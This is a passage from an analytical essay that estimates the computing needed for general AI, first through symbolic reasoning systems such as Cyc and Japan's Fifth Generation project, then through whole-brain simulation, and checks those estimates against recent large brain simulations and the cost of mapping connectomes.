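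The knowledge base has about 10,000 named contexts, and narrow ones inherit assertions from broader ones. Whatever is true in Texas is generally true in Austin, so the staff need to enter it only once. A program that works within one context can ignore assertions from unrelated ones, which lowers *b*. The assertions are also shorter, because they needn't repeat shared assumptions such as the year. Lenat and Marcus say that this makes reasoning within a context very efficient, but they don't give a figure.

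Their evidence on speed in general is just as weak. They report that Cyc often produces hundred-step arguments in seconds, but concede that it is often not fast enough and can't match chatbots in conversation. They give no test questions or table of times with either statement. Cycorp has kept the code of its reasoning program and the full list of reasoners private, so outsiders can't easily supply the missing measurements. Average times alone wouldn't be enough, because Cyc abandons questions that exceed their time limit. Its average can therefore look good even if it fails on most of the hard ones.

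### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan made the one large attempt to set a hardware target for this kind of AI. In 1982 its government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, run by a new institute, ICOT, to build a computer that could perform 100 million logical inferences per second. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The investment was roughly twice what Cyc cost over four decades.

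ICOT met the target by using parallel machines, as Bibel (1992) confirms in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. Its largest machine had 512 processors. *What is PIM?*, ICOT's description of its hardware, gives that machine's speed as about 250 million steps per second. Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, give 150 million for the project's hardware and software together.

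These steps are very simple. The figure of 250 million comes from "append", a program that joins two lists by moving one item at a time. Only one rule applies at each point, so *b* is 1 and there is nothing to search. ICOT equated 250 million of these steps with 3.6 billion machine instructions, or about 14 instructions per step. A laptop today executes tens of billions of instructions per second, so at the same ratio it would reach more than ten times the project's target.

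The extra speed helped with some problems. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, describes an open mathematics problem that ICOT's theorem prover solved in three hours on 256 processors. One processor would have needed a month. This fits ICOT's measurement that the same program ran 220 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, since 220 times three hours is about 27 days. Stickel saw the difference as qualitative, because few people would have attempted a month-long calculation. But in a blind search with *b* = 10, a machine 220 times as fast gets only two or three levels deeper.

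Faster machines didn't produce common sense, as McCarthy had predicted near the start. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he called building the parallel machines a straightforward engineering task that would almost certainly succeed, but said common sense needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He was told "no-one" was working on common sense when he asked during a visit to ICOT.

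The project's evaluators disagreed about its value. Bibel thought the decision to rely exclusively on logic had succeeded in every respect and that it made software far quicker to write. Feigenbaum and Shrobe reported that the applications never got beyond demonstrations, which disappointed the participating companies. The specialised processors also lacked commercial appeal, according to the *Report on ICOT*, while mass sales of ordinary processors paid for steady improvements. ICOT later moved its software to standard Unix machines.

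Lenat blamed the way the project organised concepts. In the interview, he said its designers gave each concept only one parent, so a table could be classed as a wooden object or a flat object but not both. He was describing a rival many years later, and he said there were about half a dozen reasons for the failure. Still, neither he nor these evaluators suggested that the project fell short because its machines were too slow.

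### Were the computers already fast enough?

McCarthy held a stronger view of hardware than his comments on the Japanese project suggest. In 2007 he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that this was the standard view in AI in the 1970s, when McCarthy was his adviser and their computers ran about a million instructions per second. McCarthy joked that the missing ingredient was two Newtons and three Einsteins.

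He argued that when a program needs a great deal of computing to match a person, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Chess programs, for example, did thousands or even millions of times as much computation as they would have needed if their designers had better understood how people divide up a position. This is a good reason to expect more efficient programs, but it doesn't show that they would fit on a computer from 1977. The claim is also hard to test, because its supporters can blame any failure on missing ideas. Refuting it requires finding a minimum amount of work that every possible program must do.

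By Moravec's figures, the retina has about a million effective pixels and assesses each about ten times per second. That makes ten million values per second, so a computer that executes a million instructions per second can't read them all. Efficient vision programs need over 100 calculations for each value, or about a billion per second. Old computers therefore couldn't process an image in anything like the detail that the retina does, though they might still manage some machine vision with coarser images.

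In an essay that Ars Electronica published, Moravec recalled that early reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as college freshmen, while the best robot control programs took hours. When robotics researchers got computers 100 times as fast in the 1990s, robots began to succeed at tasks such as driving long distances. Researchers also had better algorithms by then, so faster computers don't explain all of the progress.

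Moravec allowed that McCarthy's claim "can seem plausible for reasoning", but called it preposterous for sensing. This concession probably doesn't extend to Cyc. His earlier essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* lists common sense reasoning with seeing and hearing among the tasks people do most naturally and computers do worst. He thought the machines of the 1970s were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at what it is specially wired to do. If common sense depends on the same machinery as sight, a computer fast enough to prove theorems may still be too slow for common sense.

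We can also test McCarthy's claim against today's language models. A small one with a billion weights performs about two billion operations for each word fragment it produces, so a computer doing a million operations per second would need over half an hour per fragment. Nobody has found a far more efficient program in the nearly fifty years since the machines McCarthy had in mind, though one may still exist.

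### From a hundred-step argument to an estimate

Reasoning would take very little computing if a program always chose the right next step. Suppose each step takes 10,000 instructions, about 700 times as many as on the Japanese machines, to allow for finding the right rule among millions. A hundred-step argument then takes a million instructions, or one second on a 1970s computer with enough storage. Reasoning steps mostly compare symbols and do little decimal arithmetic, but if we count an instruction as roughly one FLOP, producing one such answer per second takes at least about 10⁶ FLOP/s, a millionth of a laptop's peak speed.

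The computing needed depends on how often the program tries a wrong step. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc produces hundred-step arguments in seconds, which allows a rough estimate. If Cyc runs for ten seconds at a million steps per second, it can try ten million steps. That is enough for a search of depth 100 only if the branching factor *b* is no more than about 1.17, so Cyc's methods must rule out nearly every wrong step. A computer a thousand times as fast would raise the limit only to about 1.26. If *b* were 1.5, the same search would take about 13,000 years on the slower machine.

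An estimator would therefore have to know whether *b* is nearer to 1.2 or 1.5 in a subject that nobody has encoded yet, and no published measurement helps with that. So there is no agreed figure for the running compute of a symbolic general AI, even though the minimum is so low. Cycorp could narrow the range by recording, for a fixed set of questions, the number of steps tried, the length of each argument found, and the share of questions abandoned. The *d*th root of the number of steps would give an effective value of *b* for each answer. If that value stayed the same as the knowledge base grew, the estimate could be extended to a larger knowledge base with some confidence.

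Perception needs additional computing. Moravec's estimate for the work of the retina alone is a thousand times the minimum for reasoning.

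## Estimating the cost of a brain simulation from its neurons and synapses

A brain simulation updates the same neurons and synapses however hard the question is, rather than searching for an answer, so the compute needed to run it is easier to estimate than that of a knowledge base. The estimator chooses a level of detail, counts the parts at that level, and multiplies the count by the operations each part needs per update and the updates per second. The memory required is the number of parts multiplied by the bytes each one needs.

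The worked example uses a human brain with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or roughly 1,200 synapses per neuron. The neuron count is fairly well established, but published synapse counts are as much as ten times higher than the one used here.

### Neurons

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, so simulating 86 billion of them in real time takes between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Four H100 chips are enough for that at their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each with 16-bit numbers.

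The Hodgkin-Huxley model of 1952 also tracks the ion channels in the cell membrane, so it has at least four changing quantities instead of one. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, uses Eugene Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations per millisecond for each neuron, which is within the range that Zanichelli and colleagues give. The total for the whole brain is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Sandberg adds that a simpler model by Izhikevich needs only 13 operations per millisecond. It has two changing quantities and can still produce bursts and many other firing patterns of real neurons.

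All three models treat the neuron as a single point, but in a real neuron the voltage at the tip of a long branch can differ from the voltage in the cell body. Multi-compartment models divide the neuron into segments, or compartments, each with its own equations, and let neighbouring compartments affect each other. With five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, the total is 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, but some models have thousands.

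### Why synapses cost more

When a spike reaches a synapse, it sets off a current in the receiving neuron that rises and then fades. The simplest programs recalculate this current at every time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. If each recalculation takes 10 operations, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for networks of spiking neurons, each synapse needs 100,000 operations per second, and 100 trillion synapses need 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Simulating the neurons themselves with single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley models would add only 1 percent.

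Synapses account for most of the computation because there are so many of them. At these rates, a neuron modeled with about a hundred Hodgkin-Huxley compartments would take as much computation as its synapses.

The figure of 10 operations is also the least certain in the calculation. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that researchers have published much less about the cost of synapse models than about the cost of neuron models.

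### Updating only when a spike arrives

Most of these updates are wasted, because neurons fire rarely. Sandberg cites a calculation that if neurons averaged more than 3.1 spikes per second, the brain would use more energy than it does. An average synapse therefore receives at most about three spikes per second, but the program updates it 10,000 times per second.

An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. This works when a formula gives the effect of a pause of any length. For example, if a weakened synapse regains half of its remaining lost strength every 100 milliseconds, it has regained seven-eighths after 300. The program can work that out in a single calculation instead of taking 3,000 small steps. At 10 operations per spike and three spikes per second, all the synapses together need 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times less than before.

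| Neuron model | Total FLOP/s, synapses updated every 0.1 ms | Total FLOP/s, synapses updated when a spike arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 10¹⁹ | 3 to 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

The choice of neuron model makes almost no difference to the total in the middle column, where synapses account for nearly all of the computation, but changes it about a hundredfold in the right-hand column.

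The saving may be smaller in practice. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, so a program can't easily skip updates for them, and the table assumes it skips none. In a dense network that fires often, the work of tracking a huge number of spikes can also cancel much of the gain. Few of the programs that neuroscientists run on graphics chips support event-driven updating. Specialised "neuromorphic" hardware does, but the largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues list, Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories, has room for only 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about a thousandth of the number of synapses in a human brain.

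### Memory

Suppose the program stores two 4-byte numbers for the current state of each synapse, plus a label for the neuron it belongs to. A 4-byte label can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, so labeling 86 billion takes five bytes. At 13 bytes per synapse, the total is 1.3 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). The neurons again add little. Five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments with four 4-byte numbers each take 80 bytes per neuron, or about 7 terabytes for the brain, which is half a percent of the storage for the synapses.

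Event-driven updating saves no memory, because the program has to store a synapse even while it is idle.

### The eleven levels of 2008

These estimates assume that neurons and synapses are the right parts to count. Sandberg and Bostrom made the same kind of estimate for most of their eleven levels of detail.

| Level | Parts to represent | Memory in bytes | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | perhaps 100 to 1,000 | ? | ? |
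| 2. Connections between brain regions | 10⁷ connections | 3 × 10⁷ | ? |
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 5 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10¹⁵ connections | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrical activity in neuron compartments | 10¹⁵ compartments | 10¹⁶ | 10²² |
| 6. Small molecules (metabolites) in each compartment | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteins as well | 10¹⁹ concentrations | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ |
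| 8. States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ states | 10²⁰ | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ states and locations | 10²¹ | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum interactions | about 10²⁶ atoms, or fewer | ? | ? |

These figures are rough, and some contain errors. The factors for level 4 are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than the stated 10¹⁸. Another table in the roadmap puts the storage for a detailed compartment model at about 10²⁸ bits, but its factors (10¹¹ neurons, 10⁴ compartments each, 14 bytes per compartment) give about 10¹⁷. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the larger number as the top of the 2008 storage range.

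They give a computing range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s for levels 3 to 9. Between those levels, the number of parts rises from 10¹³ to 10²¹, the operations per update from 1 to 1,000, and the updates per second from 100 to a million. These increases are factors of 10⁸, 10³ and 10⁴, which multiply to the overall factor of 10¹⁵.

The level of detail therefore affects the estimate more than any other assumption. Event-driven updating changes it by a factor of about 3,000 at most, and the uncertainty in the synapse count changes it by a factor of about 10. Even within level 5, the estimate depends heavily on how many compartments the program divides each neuron into. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 10,000 compartments per neuron, 2,000 times as many as the five in the example above.

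They didn't worry much about single factors of ten, because computing was getting cheaper so fast that an error of that size moved their forecasts by only about five years. The fifteen factors of ten between level 3 and level 9 mattered much more. On their optimistic trend, a million dollars would buy enough computing for level 3 in 2008 and for level 9 in 2063. On their cautious trend, it would do so in 2023 and 2119.

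Nobody knows which level is necessary, but there are reasons to doubt that a simulation needs the most detailed levels at the bottom of the table. Sandberg calculates that physics limits a 20-watt brain at body temperature to roughly 10²² information-erasing operations per second. A simulation at 10³⁰ FLOP/s would do a hundred million times as many operations, most of them to follow the chemistry, whether or not that chemistry affects what the brain computes. This doesn't prove that the chemistry can be ignored, because a crude model could still get the important part wrong. Level 10 looks impractical whether or not it is necessary. Programs that follow individual atoms usually simulate billionths of a second or less, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron that way for a useful length of time.

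Researchers can settle the question by simulating the same small brain at several levels of detail and finding where more detail stops improving the match with the living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend doing this with worms, fish larvae and fruit flies before anyone pays to simulate a mammal's brain.

### The two scenarios of 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues chose two scenarios near levels 4 and 5 for their own hardware estimates. The simpler one combines integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose current rises and fades in a fixed way. The more complex one has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron, and its synapses weaken with repeated use and then recover.

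The website summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives overall figures of 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes for simulating a mouse brain, and about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain. The worked example above gives almost the same figures. A simulation of a worm or fly brain fits on one modern chip.

Max Schons, who led the project, gives lower figures in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, allowing 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron and its synapses together. For 86 billion neurons, that is 9 × 10¹⁶ to 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at most a tenth of the website's total. The time step alone could explain a difference of this size. If the program in the worked example updated its synapses every millisecond instead of every tenth of a millisecond, its total would fall from 10¹⁹ to about 10¹⁸.

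Neither scenario is an upper limit, because both leave out neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond), glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and long-term plasticity (the lasting changes in synapses that probably underlie learning). Without long-term plasticity, a simulated brain could not form new memories, so it would fail the learning tasks in the DeepMind test however fast it ran. Adding it would mean storing more numbers for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

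A simulated brain also needs a simulated body and an environment to perceive. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a detailed body and several times that for a convincing environment. Together these are negligible next to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but they would be a noticeable share of the lowest event-driven total.

### Why memory and connections are the bottleneck

Colossus 2 has a peak speed more than a hundred times the 10¹⁹ FLOP/s required for a human-scale simulation, but this doesn't mean it could run one. A chip reaches its peak only if data arrives fast enough, and a brain simulation does very little arithmetic on each number it fetches.

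An H100 can do roughly 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Updating a synapse takes only 10 operations, but it means reading 8 bytes and writing 8 back, which takes as long as 4,800 operations, so the chip would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. A program that visited every synapse 10,000 times a second would need nearly five million H100s to run at the speed of a living brain, about three times as many as Colossus 2 contains. An event-driven program avoids most of this data transfer. Memory capacity is then likely to be the limit, since storing 1 to 3 petabytes takes about 12,000 to 38,000 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that simulating a human brain would take 20,000 chips and a mouse brain 20, and expects the chips to spend most of their time moving data.

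Connections between chips are also a problem. A neuron's 1,200 synapses may be spread over hundreds of chips, and each chip must receive the neuron's spikes before it can continue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data to and from memory) 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to growth of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. A forecast based on FLOP/s alone will therefore be too optimistic about brain simulation, and the error grows each year.

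### Mapping the wiring

To copy a brain, the builders also have to find out which neurons connect to which. They preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people proofread the result. The finished map is called a connectome.

Twenty of the fastest electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues' figures. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) estimates that a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one in the same time would take about 48,000 microscopes. At $0.5 million to $10 million each, they would cost $24 billion to $480 billion.

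**Tracing.** This step is mostly computing, and it has become far faster. Schons's guide estimates that tracing a mouse brain on 1,000 graphics chips would have taken 226 years in 2022 and would take one or two years now. Even one year on 1,000 chips is as much chip time as his 20-chip mouse brain simulation would use in fifty years.

Even rare errors in tracing nerve fibres matter because the fibres are long. A 1-millimetre fibre passes through 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart. If the software lost track of a fibre in only one image out of 100,000, its tracings of about four in ten fibres this long would be broken. Human proofreaders have to find and repair these breaks, along with places where the software joined two neurons by mistake. They have fully proofread only about 2 percent of the neurons in the best-known cubic millimetre of mouse brain.

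Mapping has nevertheless become much cheaper. The first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Researchers have also finished much larger maps than the worm's, including the map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in Janelia Research Campus's *Male CNS Connectome*.

Mouse neurons are bigger and more tangled, so the cost of mapping a mouse brain can't be estimated by multiplying its 70 million neurons by $100, which would give $7 billion. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion in total. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite upwards of $1 billion for proofreading a whole mouse brain, and Schons reports $7 billion to $21 billion from a study by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity.

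Much of this spread comes from differences in hours and wages. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, or about three hours per neuron. That is fifty times the labour that went into Cyc. The higher prices per neuron are based on pyramidal cells of the cortex, which are among the hardest to trace and can take 40 hours each. At $10 an hour, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work, 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion. A total of $7 billion to $21 billion would require a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year.

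E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing an alternative method, says that proofreading makes up more than 95 percent of the total cost. But the share is 86 to 95 percent in its own breakdown, which lists $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning and tracing, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading.

AI may remove most of this proofreading work. PATHFINDER, a system that Google researchers introduced in 2025, proposes ways to join traced fragments and then checks whether the result has the shape of a real neuron. Its developers reported 84 times as much proofreading per hour on high-quality images. If that held for a whole mouse brain, 100,000 person-years would shrink to about 1,200, less than Cyc took. The gain may be smaller on other datasets, because image quality varies and missing slices cause many of the errors.

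E11 Bio's approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart by getting each one to produce its own combination of marker proteins. The software could then recognise a neuron on the far side of a damaged slice. The combinations don't have to be unique. With 25 markers there are 34 million combinations for some 80 billion human neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that only about 10 million neurons would connect to another with the same combination. Delivering the markers is harder, because the viruses that carry them through the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

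Schons thinks that these advances, together with swelling the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, could deliver a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, though later in the essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. He multiplies the $100 million by a thousand to estimate about $100 billion for a human connectome. His budget for the entire first human emulation, in the late 2040s, is only tens of billions, so he must expect mapping to become much cheaper by then. He allows for a tenfold error in cost.

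### Fitting the model

A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that a perfect scan of a brain is useless without the rules by which its neurons compute. Builders have to fit the model, adjusting its parameters until its activity matches recordings from living neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate how much computing this fitting takes, but we can estimate it roughly if the program uses the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains neural networks. Each pass runs the simulation over the recorded period and then works backwards to find which numbers to change, which takes about three times as much computing as running the simulation alone. If the builders have one hour of recordings and make 1,000 passes, fitting takes as much computing as running the simulation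 for about 11 million seconds. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, that is roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, or about twenty hours of Colossus 2 at its peak speed with 16-bit numbers. The number of passes is a guess, and the memory bottleneck would slow this down too, but computing probably isn't what makes fitting hard.

Recording neural activity is the harder part. According to Schons's guide, a detailed model of a neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers. A simulation of a human brain would then have 4 × 10¹⁵, thousands of times as many as the largest language models of 2025. Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would yield 14 billion measurements per second. The best optical methods record about a million neurons 20 times a second, which yields 20 million measurements per second, 700 times too few. In humans, researchers can record only hundreds of individual neurons at once. Even for the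 worm, one analysis found that highly predictive models would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist.

More passes can't make up for missing data, because quite different settings can produce the same recorded activity and the program can't determine which are right. With the wrong settings, the simulation may behave differently from the brain in a new situation.

One way around this is to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. A 2021 study of mouse cortex found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength, so a good enough map of a brain could supply some of the missing numbers without recordings of that brain's activity. Researchers would still need many paired measurements of structure and activity to learn such rules for other parts of the neuron. One project to collect such data, which recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and then scanned the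 same animal's brain, has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

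## Checking the estimates against brain simulations that have been run

Two teams in China have simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, and a team from Japan and the United States has simulated the whole cortex of a mouse, modeling each neuron in much more detail. We can use their results to compare the previous section's estimates with the performance of real machines.

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents the Digital Brain, built at Fudan University in Shanghai. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on LineShine with about twice as many synapses. It also gives the size and speed of the mouse simulation, which ran on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. In the table, a node is one of the thousands of separate computers that make up a supercomputer.

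| | Digital Brain | Mouse cortex | CerebroSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion, integrate-and-fire | 9 million, detailed | 86 billion, integrate-and-fire |
| Synapses | 47.8 trillion | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Machine | 14,012 graphics chips | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku | 18,432 nodes of LineShine |
| Rated speed of the hardware used, in FLOP/s | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Sustained speed, in FLOP/s | no overall figure | 7.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
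| Slowdown factor | 65 to 119 | up to 32 | not stated |

Large simulations used to be much slower. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists a 2014 run on Japan's K computer that took 2,481 seconds to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. In 2019 another team simulated 6 billion neurons on fewer nodes of the same machine, taking 322 seconds per simulated second. The hardware hadn't changed, so the gain must have come from better software and a model that was easier to divide among the nodes.

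### How far the machines fell short of their peak

In the fastest run of **Digital Brain**, neurons fired about seven times per second. By the event-driven method, one simulated second at that rate should take 4 to 7 × 10¹⁵ operations, which the machine could do in about a twentieth of a second at peak speed. The simulated second took 65 seconds to run, over a thousand times as long.

Raising the average firing rate from 7 to 30 spikes per second increased the time only from 65 to 119 seconds. If the relationship is roughly linear, about 50 of the 65 seconds would remain even if no neuron fired. Uneven loading of the chips probably explains much of this remaining time. Neurons in the cerebellum have only 100 synapses each in this model, while those in the cortex have 1,000, so many more cerebellar neurons fit in a chip's memory. Some chips hold 61 million neurons, ten times the average, and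 the other chips must wait for them at every step.

The model also has only half the stated 47.8 trillion synapses. Each of the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum has 1,000 inputs, and each of the 69 billion inside it has 100, for a total of about 23.9 trillion connections. Lu and colleagues probably counted each connection twice because it acts through two kinds of receptor.

According to GeekWire, Fugaku needed at most 32 seconds to simulate each second of mouse cortex activity, and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, said simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower than real time. At 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 32 seconds of computing comes to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 26 billion per neuron.

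If each human neuron took as much computation as a neuron in the mouse simulation, simulating all 86 billion in real time would require about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 estimate for neurons divided into compartments was 10²² FLOP/s, which is within a factor of five and very good for an estimate made 17 years earlier. But their figure counts only useful operations. The mouse simulation sustained just under 2 percent of the rated speed of the nodes it used. At that efficiency, a human-sized version would need hardware rated at over 10²³ FLOP/s.

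**CerebroSim.** Each LineShine node has a peak speed of 120.6 trillion FLOP/s, so 18,432 nodes have a combined peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. CerebroSim sustained 1.1 percent of that. On the standard TOP500 test, the whole machine reaches about 80 percent of its peak, based on the score in Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). The test solves a very large system of linear equations, and the program can use each number many times after fetching it.

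The main part of the CerebroSim run took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues don't say how much brain time it covered, so we can't calculate its slowdown factor. The total computation, 7 × 10¹⁹ operations at the sustained speed, gives only a wide range. It is enough for about seven seconds of brain time if the program recalculates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, or for several hours if it does the minimum work when a spike arrives. Several hours would mean the simulation ran faster than a living brain, which the team would surely have mentioned.

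This is also a reason not to judge a simulation by its sustained FLOP/s. A program that performs needless updates can sustain more FLOP/s than one that skips them, while simulating less brain time.

The memory estimate holds up better. CerebroSim needs at least 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes of memory each, or 2.7 petabytes in total, to hold the whole brain model. The true requirement may be lower, because the team mostly doubled or quadrupled the number of nodes from one test to the next. Either way, the requirement is consistent with the 1 to 3 petabytes that Zanichelli and colleagues estimated.

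### Why spikes waste computing power

When a neuron fires, the program has to send a message to every part of the machine that holds one of its target neurons. CerebroSim runs as 294,912 separate processes, and the average process sends spikes to about 19,000 others. The messages average 357 bytes. Network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so messages this small use about 4 percent of a link's capacity.

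When a spike arrives, a processor looks up the synapses it affects and adds a small number to the state of each target neuron. The targets are scattered across memory, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Lu and colleagues measured this on the Digital Brain's chips, which have a peak of about 9 trillion FLOP/s each. The chips added up incoming spikes at 2 to 3 billion operations per second, about 0.03 percent of their peak. They updated the neurons at 50 to 150 billion operations per second, under 2 percent of the peak.

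Feng and colleagues reduced the waste by exploiting the time signals take to travel along nerve fibres. In CerebroSim, the average spike is due at its target 76 time steps after it leaves, so the program can hold it back and send it together with others going the same way. Simulations with this method ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software.

Simulations would also run faster with a different wiring pattern. Lu and colleagues tested an artificial network in which each small region connects to only two neighbours. It ran much faster than a network with brain-like wiring, although both had the same number of neurons and of synapses per neuron. The artificial network is useful only as a comparison, but it shows that the brain's pattern of connections accounts for part of the computing time.

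An estimator who knows only a machine's peak speed should therefore assume that a brain simulation can use about 1 percent of it, and less if the load is badly balanced. At the Digital Brain's efficiency, running as fast as a living brain would take 65 times the hardware, with a peak of about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about three times LineShine's.

Other groups also expect to simulate 100 trillion synapses. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) ran networks on up to 1,024 graphics chips, with about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. They project that their software could handle 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a German supercomputer. To estimate what larger machines could do, they had four chips each build its share of a bigger network, without simulating any activity in it.

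### What the simulated brains did

The Digital Brain's wiring is based on brain scans of Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. Lu and colleagues divided Feng's brain into cubes 3 millimetres wide. A cube in the cortex holds about 800,000 neurons. They used one kind of scan to estimate how strongly each pair of cubes is connected. The program then drew individual connections at random to match these estimates, using a general template for the layers of the cortex, so no synapse in the model corresponds to a particular synapse in Feng's brain.

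Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) acknowledge several limitations in a preprint of the paper. The scans show that two regions are connected but not which way the signals go. The model also ignores the time signals take to travel, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn.

The team adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model reproduced Feng's brain activity, as measured by functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen. They first fitted a smaller network of 200 million neurons, then used the results to set the strengths in the full model. In the resting state, the fitted signals had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones. The program had adjusted the model to follow those same signals, so the correlation mostly shows that the fitting method works.

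A picture-rating task was a better test. One of the researchers looked at pictures in a scanner and rated how pleasant they were. The simulation couldn't process the pictures, so the team gave it input chosen to reproduce the recorded activity of the primary visual cortex. The average correlation between the simulated and real signals was 0.52 across the whole brain. Regions with more connections to the visual area matched better, which suggests that the scanned wiring carries some useful information.

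The simulated picture ratings came from a separate statistical formula, not from the simulation itself. The team trained the formula on the person's real brain activity and ratings, then applied it to the simulated activity. The resulting ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, so they accounted for about a third of the variation in one person's answers to about 30 pictures.

CerebroSim has twice the Digital Brain's stated number of synapses and includes signal delays, but its paper reports less about what the model does. The paper compares plots of spikes from 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic version, and describes the epileptic version's firing as more irregular and clustered. The model's wiring also comes from brain-scan statistics, and its synapses are fixed. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they think too little is known to set its parameters across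 a whole brain.

Fixed synapses also save memory, because the program can generate each synapse's target, strength and delay from a random-number formula when it needs them instead of storing them. In a test simulating a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22 percent of what it had been. But the method works only if the synapses are random and never change. A program that simulated a mapped brain would have to store the map, and one that could learn would have to store every change.

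The mouse simulation has a different purpose. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* presents it as a way to study how seizures spread or how brain waves affect attention, and doesn't describe any behaviour.

The two human-scale models have as many neurons as a person, and CerebroSim has about as many synapses by the usual estimate, but neither produces intelligent behaviour such as answering a question or controlling a body. This is strong evidence that computing speed isn't what limits the approach at this level of detail. Nobody knows how a human brain is wired, how strong its synapses are, or what rules they follow when they change, and a faster computer can't supply that information.

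### When more computing would help

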